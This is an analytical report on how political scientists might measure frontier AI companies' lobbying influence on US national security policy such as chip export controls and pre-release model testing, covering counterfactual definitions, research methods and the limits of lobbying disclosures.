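# Measuring AI companies' influence on national security policy

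## What would it mean for an AI company to influence national security policy?

Governments now treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. They restrict who may buy the chips used to train it, set terms for its use by soldiers and intelligence officers, and ask to examine new models for dangerous abilities before release. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier AI companies. They have a large stake in these rules, and they hire lobbyists, meet heads of government, respond to official requests for comment and publish their own proposals. Some of what they ask for later appears in policy, but it is harder to tell whether it appears because they asked.

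Political scientists mostly treat influence as a kind of causation. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, follows an older definition on which an actor has influence when its preferences about an outcome help to cause that outcome. For an AI company, the natural comparison is between what a government did and what it would have done without the company's efforts. If P₁ is the policy with those efforts and P₀ is the policy without them, influence is P₁ − P₀. The subtraction is literal where a policy contains a number, such as a performance threshold or a count of days. Elsewhere it is figurative, but the same logic applies. P₀ has to be inferred, because the government makes its decision only once, with the company's efforts already under way.

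Imagining policy "without the company's efforts" means removing its lobbying, meetings and proposals, but keeping the company and its products. Suppose a company releases a model that is alarmingly good at breaking into computers, and officials write a rule in response. The product changed policy, but this doesn't count as influence because nobody at the company was trying to change it. If it did count, nearly every AI policy would be an instance of company influence, since without the companies there would be nothing to make policy about. The narrower definition does miss most of what political scientists call structural power, a channel of influence listed by Dür in which officials accommodate businesses because they care where those businesses will invest, whether or not a lobbyist contacts them.

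Access, lobbying effort and agreement with a government can all look like influence but occur without it. Access is contact with officials through meetings, advisory seats or personal ties, but an official can listen to a company and then do what she had already planned. Effort is also an unreliable sign of influence. Dür points out that groups sometimes lobby hard to please their own members, and sometimes hardly lobby at all because officials have already given way in anticipation. The European Commission, for example, probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any change to farm subsidies. The definition of influence covers that case only if it counts the effort officials expected as well as the effort they saw. Agreement between a company and a government may mean only that both responded to the same news.

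Whether a company gets the policies it wants is an unreliable measure of its influence, though it is the most tempting substitute. A company can get everything it asked for by luck, and it can lose but still have had influence if its lobbying prevented something worse that a rival group was pushing for.

### An invented example

Suppose a government requires a licence to export any AI chip that scores above 100 on some measure of performance. In March, a frontier AI company asks the Commerce Department in a letter to lower the threshold to 60, arguing that chips between 60 and 100 are good enough to train a dangerous model. Two of the company's executives meet officials in April. In June, the department lowers the threshold to 60 and gives much the same reason.

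In one history that fits, officials had meant to leave the threshold at 100. The company's letter contained an estimate of training costs that the officials had not seen before, their own engineers checked it, and the officials changed their minds. P₀ is 100, P₁ is 60, and the company moved the threshold by 40 points.

But perhaps officials had already settled on 60 in January, after reading intelligence about what a foreign army was buying. In that case, the company had no influence, even though officials read its letter and agreed with it. The company and the government may also have been reacting to the same event, such as the release of a strong Chinese model, which would then have caused both the request and the rule.

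Or an official may have let slip in February that a rule was coming, and the company then asked for it. Calling for what the government is about to do makes a company look like a responsible partner to officials and look effective to investors, and the request has no downside. In this case the company again had no influence on the government. If anything, the government influenced the company's stated position.

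All three histories leave the same public record, which consists of a letter, a meeting, and a rule, with matching reasons and dates in the right order. More letters or meetings would not help tell the histories apart, because each is consistent with any number of them. It would help to find a January draft that already contains the figure 60, a record of the February lunch, or a memo in which an engineer says that the cost estimate was new. Methods exist for finding and weighing such evidence, but they all start from the problem of telling these histories apart.

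Real cases are probably messier. Officials might have decided on 80 and then moved to 60 after the letter, in which case the company's influence was 20 points. Or they might have reached 60 on their own a year later, in which case the company brought the decision forward by a year.

### The policies and the people who make them

Export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell specified goods abroad, are the most developed of the policies at stake. Since 2018 US officials have used them to keep a lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Congress has delegated the power to control exports to the President, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the rules. A policy change can start with the President. According to the Congressional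 Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a 25% payment. In January the bureau issued a rule replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The President must still notify a Senate and a House committee before amending the regulations, and one bill, H.R. 6875, would bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved them by law.

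A different set of officials is responsible for military and intelligence use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on 5 June, went to the secretaries of State, the Treasury, War, Energy and Homeland Security, the heads of national intelligence and the CIA, and the President's own advisers, among others. According to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Secretary of War must issue a new directive on autonomy in weapons, and agencies must ensure that no outside body can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. AI suppliers have an interest in how officials apply the second requirement.

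The Commerce Department used to have the main responsibility for testing AI models before release. CAISI, a centre within its standards institute, signed voluntary agreements with major developers to check unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, traces this process to the Biden administration. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities. They must consult Commerce, among others. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before they share such a model with other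 trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

No single person or agency is in charge of strategy toward China. In practice, it results partly from the other policies, and members of Congress also shape it. In April 2026, the think-tank chair Dmitri Alperovitch urged the House select committee on China to close loopholes in the chip controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members. The week before the announcement, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White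 House and said that they had signed a voluntary accord, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). All three of the histories above would produce this sequence, so the order of events does not show that the meeting led to the task force.

### Agenda, beliefs, wording, decision

A company that fails to influence a policy at one stage may have succeeded at another, so it helps to ask at which stage the difference between P₁ and P₀ arose. The earliest stage is agenda-setting, when officials decide whether to take up a question at all. Interest groups may also shape a European law before the Commission publishes its proposal, and then have nothing left to ask for. Dür imagines a researcher who watches such a law pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups did not matter.

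Influence on officials' beliefs is harder to see. Officials act on what they believe about how capable the best models are and how far behind China is. A company may change those beliefs without any policy changing that year, and the new beliefs can affect a later decision that the company never lobbied on.

Outsiders usually look for influence in a policy's wording, since anyone can compare drafts. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts of the June order had set 90 days of early government access, against 30 in the signed text. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The period was therefore cut by 60 of the 76 days those officials wanted removed, or nearly four-fifths. That figure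 measures preference attainment, the degree to which an outcome matches what a group asked for. The industry's influence could be 60 days, if the government would otherwise have kept 90, or nothing, if it cut the period for its own reasons. The influence could even be more than 60 days, if someone inside the government was pressing for longer than 90.

An official acknowledgement of a company's input is limited evidence that the input changed policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies often cite comments they reject because doing so makes the rule easier to defend in court.

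Whether an order is signed is a separate matter from how it is worded, and a company may improve the text of an order it would rather have stopped. Some of the policy is also decided after the signing. The June order gave agencies 60 days to decide what makes a model "covered", and that threshold may matter more to a developer than anything in the published text.

### Blocked policies and secret ones

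Passing a policy produces drafts, a signed text, press briefings and law firms' summaries, but blocking one early may leave no public record. If an official suggests an idea in a memo and it goes no further because a company objects, outsiders see the same result as if nobody had suggested it. Dür describes the same problem in studies that draw their cases from the European Commission's published proposals. These studies leave out proposals that lobbyists blocked before publication, so they underestimate influence.

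The public occasionally learns of a halted policy. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical version of the June order in late May, after it had already invited top AI executives. People outside the government noticed because the draft was so close to signature. If the White House had dropped it a month earlier, they might never have known. Knowing about the postponement also doesn't establish its cause, since executives, advisers and the President could each have had reasons to wait.

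The public record is even thinner for national security policy. For most US regulations, the law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final one. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from those requirements and from the usual provisions for review by courts. The Commerce Department can still ask for comments on a chip rule, but it does not have to. Individual licences have long been more private than the rules. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the department withhold information about licence applications under an export law that Congress has since replaced.

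Lobbying law has a similar gap. Its definitions, also in the U.S. Code, exclude any contact that a lobbyist could not report without disclosing legally protected information. They also exclude written answers to an official's request for specific information, which are one of the more likely ways for a company's technical knowledge to reach the government. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, the June order adds classified evaluation to testing arrangements that had been publicly reported.

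Secrecy can hide a company's influence, a problem familiar from other fields. Researchers who find no trace of lobbying may conclude that there was none, and so, in Dür's phrase, take "the absence of proof" for "proof of absence". Secrecy can also exaggerate a company's influence, which seems to be less appreciated. The better the government hides its reasons for a policy, the more a vocal company will appear to have supplied them. In the invented example, the company's letter was public, but the intelligence that had settled the matter in January was classified, so an outsider would see no explanation for the rule except the company's argument.

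### Influence is not wrongdoing

Influence, as defined here, can be legitimate. For example, a developer might find that its new model can break into software that banks rely on and tell the NSA, which then has the banks warned and the flaw repaired. The developer's influence would be large, and most people would be glad of it. Conversely, an executive can commit a crime without influencing policy, by bribing an official to do what the official had already decided to do.

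Governments lack information that AI companies have, and they ask for it. The June order sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and AI companies are to find and repair software flaws together. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Dür and de Bièvre (2007), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, allow that interest groups may improve decisions, though intense pressure can also keep officials from choosing the most efficient policy. Bell and Hindmoor (2024), in *Business politics is usually about attempts to exert influence rather than power*, argue from Australian evidence that much of the lobbying scholars classify as business power is really an attempt to reach negotiated agreements.

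The serious worry is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is unusually prone to capture because the technology moves fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. A rule that suits a company does not prove capture or influence.

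Tran and colleagues extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for the length of the comments. This counts against the idea that firms overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. It is little evidence about private meetings and classified briefings, where a frontier AI company's knowledge would be hardest for anyone else to check. Firms can also cause harm without saying anything false. *Law Proofing the Future* describes firms that recommend their own internal practices to regulators as "best practices", knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply.

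## How do political scientists measure lobbying influence?

Every measure of influence relies on some substitute for P₀, the policy that would have resulted without the company's efforts. Dür sorts the methods used to study influence in the European Union into three groups, which apply just as well to Washington. Researchers can reconstruct how one decision came about (process tracing), ask people who was influential (attributed influence), or compare what groups wanted with what they got (preference attainment).

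### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher takes a single decision and tries to document every step between a group's wishes and the outcome. She finds out what the group wanted, what it did, which officials it reached and how they responded. She then checks how closely the outcome matched the group's wishes and whether the group said it was satisfied. Dür's main example is a 1995 study by Maria Green Cowles, who argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, helped get the Single European Act passed in the 1980s. Cowles cited the group's access to key decision-makers, the timing of its campaign, and the fact that its ideas reappeared in the decisions.

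As in the invented chip example, access, matching content and timing can't settle a case by themselves, so the researcher also looks for evidence that only one explanation predicts. Because she is studying only one decision, she has time to learn nearly everything that influenced it. She can also ask the people involved awkward questions.

Dür concludes that the method tends to underestimate influence, because a strict researcher wants evidence for every link in the causal chain and secret lobbying leaves some of that evidence missing. Interviews can supply part of it, but lobbyists tend to claim impact and officials tend to deny that anyone swayed them. Even honest witnesses misremember, often by fitting unconnected events into a story. In Brussels, the easiest people to interview are Commission officials, who may have a stake in one version of events.

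Researchers can also agree on the facts but disagree about how much influence they show. Dür cites a case study of the Oil Companies International Maritime Forum, which opposed a proposed European fund to compensate for oil pollution. The EU did not set up the fund, and the forum moved decisions to the international level, as it had wanted. The case study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Under the counterfactual definition, neither judgement is justified without establishing whether the EU would have created the fund if the forum had not opposed it.

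A single case is also a poor guide to others, because researchers tend to pick the conflicts that attracted most public attention.

### Attributed influence

A simpler method is to ask a group how influential it is, or to ask its peers or outside experts. Their answers can cover every channel of influence at once, including private conversations that left no document, as long as the respondents know about them.

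However, the answers measure perceived influence, and respondents have reasons to distort them. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking its opponents into organising. Dür reports that campaign groups working on European trade policy complain that they have little influence and business has a lot, while business lobbyists complain of the reverse. Animal Ask, a group that studies which lobbying campaigns are worth running for animals, noted in a review of the academic literature that lobbyists rate their own success higher than objective data would. Outside experts have less to gain from distorting their answers, but they may generalise from a few famous cases or repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

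Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024 to study AI companies' influence in the United States. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

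| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and arguments officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
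| Media capture | Shaping what the press reports | 7 |

These numbers count interviews in which someone thought a channel was important. They don't measure how often the channel changed a policy, or by how much. Agenda-setting may have ranked first because it is powerful, or because companies do it in public, where think-tank staff can see it. The list may also have prompted some answers. One interviewee described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. This is decent evidence that companies make the argument, but poor evidence that they persuade officials. Neither of the two government interviewees came from the executive branch, which writes export controls and decides how soldiers may use AI.

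Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in regulatory capture, which is harder to establish than influence. They count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest because industry influenced the policymakers, so successful lobbying for a good policy isn't capture. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention, which would include nearly all successful lobbying. In George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms seek heavy regulation to keep competitors out. Most of the 2024 interviewees worried instead that AI companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition.

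The public-interest part of the definition is difficult to apply to AI. When Wei and colleagues asked what regulation should achieve, interviewees named 14 different goals, including preventing harm (raised in 15 interviews), innovation and competitiveness. A rule can serve one goal at the expense of another. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was a case of capture at the time. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those that companies make when it suits their interests.

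### Preference attainment

A researcher who measures preference attainment ignores how a decision came about and looks only at the result. She places each group's preferred outcome on a scale along with the actual outcome, and treats a short distance between them as a sign of influence. Better versions also use a starting point. Schneider and Baltz, whose work on 15 European Commission proposals Dür describes, compared each group's ideal with the first position of the responsible ministry and with the country's final position:

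score = |ideal − initial position| − |ideal − final position|

A positive score means that the government moved towards the group. Because the formula uses only positions, researchers can apply it to many decisions and can pick up influence from secret lobbying, but the score also reflects luck.

Suppose the licence threshold for AI chips is a score of 100, and officials secretly plan to cut it to 50. An AI company asks for 60, but nobody in the department reads its letter. A chipmaker asks officials to keep the threshold at 100 and shows them that chips scoring between 50 and 60 go mostly into medical scanners, so they settle on 60. The AI company got what it asked for but had no influence. The chipmaker appears to have lost, but the threshold would be 50 if it hadn't lobbied.

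| | AI company | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold it asked for | 60 | 100 |
| Score, starting from the old rule (100) | +40 | −40 |
| Score, starting from the secret plan (50) | +10 | +10 |
| Actual influence in its favour | 0 | 10 |

A researcher who starts from the old rule, the only public starting point, ranks the companies' influence in reverse order. If she somehow obtains the secret plan and starts from that instead, she scores the chipmaker correctly but still credits the AI company with the chipmaker's work.

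A variant called paired comparison has the same problem. For each pair of actors, the researcher gives 1 to the actor whose preference was closer to the final decision and 0 to the other, or ½ to each if they tie. The AI company would therefore score 1 and the chipmaker 0. The researcher is then supposed to discount any success that had other causes, but that requires the kind of evidence that process tracing provides. The variant also penalises actors with extreme positions, however far they moved the outcome. Dür suspects this is why the United States scored well below the EU and Japan, and only slightly above the oil-exporting countries, in an application to the 1992 climate convention.

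Some researchers hope that luck will cancel out over many cases. This is reasonable if a group's luck in one case is unrelated to its luck in the next, but on AI and national security the same group may be lucky repeatedly. If officials grow steadily more worried about China, a company that always asks for tighter export controls will get much of what it wants every year, even if its lobbying has no effect. Studying more cases would then only make its influence look more certain.

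The method also depends on knowing what groups want, and public requests are often bargaining positions. A developer that would be content to give the government 30 days of early access to its models may ask for 14. If the final rule requires 30, a researcher who took the request as the developer's real preference will record a partial defeat. Some victories also matter more to a group than others. Dür points out that a group successful on only 20% of issues may have won every issue it cared about.

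Overall, Dür expects preference attainment to overestimate influence and process tracing to underestimate it, and recommends combining them. One existing scheme combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other participants and the researcher's reconstruction. Combining methods leaves open what to conclude when they disagree.

### Swiss energy lobbying, measured three ways

The methods can produce very different results. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) applied three measures to the same organisations, using a 2019 survey of 312 stakeholders in Swiss energy policy. Each organisation rated its own influence on a six-point scale. Each also listed the organisations it considered influential, and an organisation's reputation score was the number of times others named it. To measure preference attainment, the researchers compared the organisations' answers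 to 44 questions from official consultations on two energy and climate bills with the versions of the bills that parliament agreed on.

Organisations' ratings of their own influence correlated modestly with their reputations, but reputation did not correlate with preference attainment. The outcome matched an organisation's stated preference in 61% of cases, yet more than half of the organisations were not on anyone else's list of influential ones. Organisations that no one else considered influential evidently often got the outcome they wanted.

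Organisations with larger political budgets scored higher on self-rated influence and mentions by others, but slightly lower on preference attainment. The survey asked for each organisation's annual political budget in seven bands, from under 5,000 Swiss francs to over a million. Each higher band was associated with an extra 0.23 points on the self-rating scale and about 1.6 times as many mentions by others. For preference attainment, the model's coefficients imply that a non-business organisation's chance of getting its way on a typical question falls from roughly 68% in the lowest band to 61% in the highest.

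Money probably doesn't make an organisation less persuasive. Oeri and colleagues suggest that rich organisations may already have shaped the first drafts, so parliament could only take away what they had gained. Rich organisations may also run more public campaigns, which may backfire. The negative association also loses statistical significance when the researchers replace political budgets with total budgets or the number of political staff.

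The positive results also have a weakness. Oeri and colleagues find it reassuring that self-ratings and reputations agree, but a shared belief that money works would produce the same agreement. They also acknowledge that organisations may attract money because people already think they are influential. So a ranking of AI companies by lobbying budget might match their reputations in Washington fairly well and still be a bad guide to which companies changed policy.

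### Connecting spending to outcomes

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013), a review of mostly American work, describes several obstacles to statistical studies of lobbying money. One is that lobbying hardly varies from year to year. A firm that lobbied last year has a 92% chance of lobbying this year. If a group spends $100,000 on lobbying every year and wins a $1 million government contract every year, researchers can't tell whether the contract depends on the lobbying. The group may win the contract because of something missing from the data, such as being located in an important legislator's district.

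Firms also choose whether to lobby. About 10% of publicly traded US firms lobby on their own behalf, presumably because they expect to succeed. A simple comparison with the other 90% would then exaggerate what lobbying achieves. Success rates can also exaggerate the influence of groups that lobby to keep a policy as it is. If nine in ten bills fail regardless of lobbying, a group that opposes every bill will appear to win 90% of the time.

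A further difficulty with AI is that the same events can drive both lobbying and government activity. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of US lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120% in 2023. GPT-4 also came out that year, and many officials began to take AI seriously, so lobbying and government activity would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

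Researchers can get around these obstacles by finding something that changes lobbying, or its value, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In one study that de Figueiredo and Richter describe, de Figueiredo and Silverman asked whether lobbying wins universities more earmarks, which are sums that Congress sets aside for particular recipients. Universities that expect earmarks will lobby more, so a raw correlation is weak evidence that lobbying works. The researchers used the overhead rates that universities negotiate with federal agencies on research grants. They argued that a higher rate leads a university to lobby more but has no direct effect on earmarks, because the legislators who grant earmarks don't set the rate. In what economists call an instrumental-variables design, they predicted each university's lobbying from its overhead rate, then tested whether the predicted lobbying went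 with larger earmarks. They found that it did where the university's legislator sat on an appropriations committee, but found no statistically significant effect elsewhere.

Other designs use sudden events. A difference-in-differences study compares how an affected group and an unaffected group change over the same period. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used one to show that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 23% of their revenue when the senator left office. Clients evidently pay for connections, but the study doesn't show whether those connections change policy. In an event study, Jayachandran looked at share prices around May 2001, when Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party and unexpectedly gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Shares in firms that had donated more heavily to the Republicans did worse than expected from their earlier performance. Similar shocks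 occur in AI policy, for example when an official with close ties to one company resigns, but they are rare, and there are only a few frontier AI companies to compare.

Firms choose whether to lobby, so selection models first estimate that choice and then correct for it. Richter and colleagues used one as a check in a study of corporate tax. They found that a 1% increase in a firm's lobbying spending predicted an effective tax rate 1.07 percentage points lower in the next period. At that rate, spending 10% more on lobbying could cut a firm's tax rate by more than ten points, so the estimate is unlikely to hold beyond very small changes.

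The review's most relevant estimate of how lobbying affects a bill's chances of becoming law comes from Kang's 2012 study of energy policies in the 110th Congress (2007–2009). Kang built a mathematical model of a contest in which supporters and opponents of a policy both spend money they can't recover, and fitted it to lobbying data. Because this is a structural design, the results depend on the model's assumptions, including that groups rarely change strategy within a two-year session. Kang estimated that lobbying expenditure had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that the marginal return on that expenditure was 140%.

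The two findings are compatible because the policies were worth so much. Suppose a policy would bring a company $1 billion. If a 140% return means that an extra $1 million of lobbying yields $2.4 million in expected value, that lobbying only has to raise the policy's chance of passing by 0.24 percentage points. No study of a single bill could detect a change that small. A frontier AI company could therefore have good financial reason to lobby heavily, even with almost no influence on most of the decisions it lobbies about.

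Opposing lobbyists may also offset one another. De Figueiredo and Richter describe a study by Baumgartner and colleagues that followed 98 issues before Congress and nearly 2,200 advocates. The two sides of an issue usually had similar resources, and policy usually did not change, but when it did, the change tended to be large.

Few studies separate the effect of lobbying from the chance that a proposal would have succeeded anyway. Animal Ask searched for such studies and found one, limited to a single policy issue. It advised against using published success rates to forecast campaigns.

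### An experiment with state legislators

An experiment removes self-selection because the researcher decides at random who receives which message. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes one such experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as that of the growing competition between the US and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others gave expert information with fact sheets, and a control message gave only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the material, or signed up for or attended a webinar on AI. They had registered their plan in advance,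 according to the abstract of the journal version, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*.

Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control message and worked as well as expert information. The increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators responded to the control message, 13 would respond to a story. Legislators responded about equally to messages on economic competition and on social harms, whatever their party. They were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed AI legislation, and legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more overall.

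This is better causal evidence than anything in the 17 interviews, but it concerns a very early step. A click shows that a message caught a legislator's attention, which matters for agenda-setting, but not whether the legislator came to believe the message or voted differently because of it. The sender was a think tank with nothing to sell, and legislators might have been more wary of a company. The result may also be out of date. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states because later developments had cast doubt on whether AI policy would stay as bipartisan as it first appeared.

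Experiments can measure how information affects legislators' positions on particular policies, as well as what they click on. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in a Southern state legislature, conducted on behalf of a caucus of its members. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, gave each of about 75 legislators four of them at random, and looked at how the information affected their positions on the bills. However, a briefing from colleagues is quite different from a company's pitch.

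Neither experiment involved executive officials, who make most national security decisions about AI. An official setting a chip threshold may have engineers on her staff, classified intelligence and years of dealings with the companies concerned. A vivid story about China might sway her less than it would a state legislator who is new to the subject. A company's private estimate of what a chip can do might have much more effect, if she has no other source for it. Schiff and Schiff chose state legislators partly because there were enough of them for a statistical analysis. So few people decide on an export threshold that a similar experiment on them could detect only an enormous effect, even if a government allowed it.

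## What do lobbying disclosures show, and what do they omit?

US law requires registered lobbyists and their employers to report their lobbying spending, the issues they lobbied on and the government bodies they contacted every quarter. News stories about AI companies' influence in Washington often start with these disclosures, which are public and allow comparisons between companies that interviews and leaked drafts don't. But the disclosures measure effort, which is only loosely related to influence, and they cover only the effort that the law defines as lobbying.

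### Who has to report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers only some of the people who try to persuade officials. Under the Act, a lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A company that employs such a person must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 per client, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025).

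These sums are trivial for a frontier AI company. The 20% test matters more, because it keeps most executives' names out of the disclosures. The guidance describes a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a Pentagon official. He spends too little time lobbying to count as a lobbyist, so his company adds his plane ticket and a share of his salary to its total but does not report his name. It apparently need not list the Pentagon either, since the list of bodies contacted covers only contacts by lobbyists. If the head of an AI company has dinner with the Secretary of War, the dinner may appear only as a few thousand dollars in a reported total of a million or more.

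A lobbying contact also has to reach a "covered official". In Congress, that means members and nearly all of their staff. In the executive branch, it means the President, the Vice President, White House staff, the top officials of each department, lower-ranking political appointees, and generals and admirals. The definition excludes most career officials, including very senior ones. An engineer at the Bureau of Industry and Security who works out where to set a chip threshold is normally a career official, so a company's scientists could call her every week to argue for a different number without making a lobbying contact. The same is true of an army colonel testing an AI system. This may be the largest gap in the disclosures for national security policy, because career staff do much of the technical work and AI companies are unusually well placed to make technical arguments.

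### An Anthropic disclosure, line by line

A registered company must file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. If it spent $5,000 or more, it estimates its spending in good faith to the nearest $10,000. It also chooses general issue codes from a list, describes the specific issues under each code, and names its lobbyists and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted.

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Its disclosure for the quarter lists "Matters related to Export Controls and Distillation" under the code for the computer industry. (Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one.) Other entries cover national security and cybersecurity, AI legislation and standards, and the effects of AI on workers. The company's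 lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, among others, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

By the end of June, Anthropic was paying people to lobby the federal government on export controls and distillation. If the company later claimed that it had never raised distillation in Washington, the disclosure would be good evidence against that claim.

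Lobbying disclosure forms have no space for a company's position, so they don't show what Anthropic asked for. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic has argued publicly for tight controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued against them. Anyone measuring preference attainment therefore has to find companies' preferences in public statements or leaked letters.

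Some companies' disclosures are also more specific than others', and a company's own can vary from year to year. Anthropic named the "Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule", a Biden-era rule on chip exports worldwide, in its disclosure for the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a website that analyses lobbying records. "Export controls" alone could refer to that rule, to the sale of one Nvidia chip to China, or to smuggling. Under the House guidance, a bill number alone is inadequate because the public should be able to learn the specific issue from the disclosure itself. By that standard, "matters related to" a whole field of policy seems too vague. And because export controls are listed on the same page as standards and workforce policy, a reader can't tell which subjects the lobbyists raised with the White House and which with Commerce.

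In the invented chip example, the company would have filed one disclosure in April, covering its letter, and another in July, after the decision, covering the executives' meetings. Both might list export controls and the Commerce Department. Neither would contain the figure 60 or, most likely, the executives' names. Each disclosure also covers a whole quarter, which is too long to show whether a given contact came before or after officials made up their minds.

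### Three ways to calculate a total

Companies' spending reports don't all cover the same activities, because companies can choose between two definitions of lobbying. Method A uses the lobbying law's definition, which excludes grass-roots campaigns (attempts to get members of the public to contact officials) and lobbying of state governments. Method C uses the tax code's definition, which includes both. A company that chooses Method C must use it for the whole calendar year and may not subtract the state or grass-roots spending. Method B is a similar option for charities.

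Suppose two AI companies each spend $1 million on lobbying the federal government and $500,000 on fighting a bill in California. One uses Method A, which excludes the state spending, and reports $1 million. The other uses Method C, which includes it, and reports $1.5 million. Someone comparing the two reports could wrongly conclude that the second company spends 50% more on federal lobbying.

Method C can also make a total too small, because the tax code covers fewer executive officials than the lobbying law does. Some conversations with political appointees at Commerce or the Pentagon count under Method A but not under Method C, so a company that lobbies mainly on export controls could appear less active than it is. Comparing two companies requires knowing which method each one ticked on its disclosure form, but news reports on quarterly totals rarely mention it.

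The amounts that lobbyists report seem fairly accurate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample of disclosures every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 of them and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses in 94% of cases. Where disclosures listed federal agencies, lobbyists could document all of the agencies in 81% of cases. The law also requires lobbyists to report government posts they held in the previous 20 years, but about 22% of disclosures may have failed to do so properly.

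However, the law doesn't require GAO's audit to look for organisations that should have registered and didn't, or to determine whether a disclosure covers all of an organisation's lobbying. The audit's findings are a reason to trust the figures that companies report, but they don't show how much lobbying goes unreported.

### Communications that are not "lobbying contacts"

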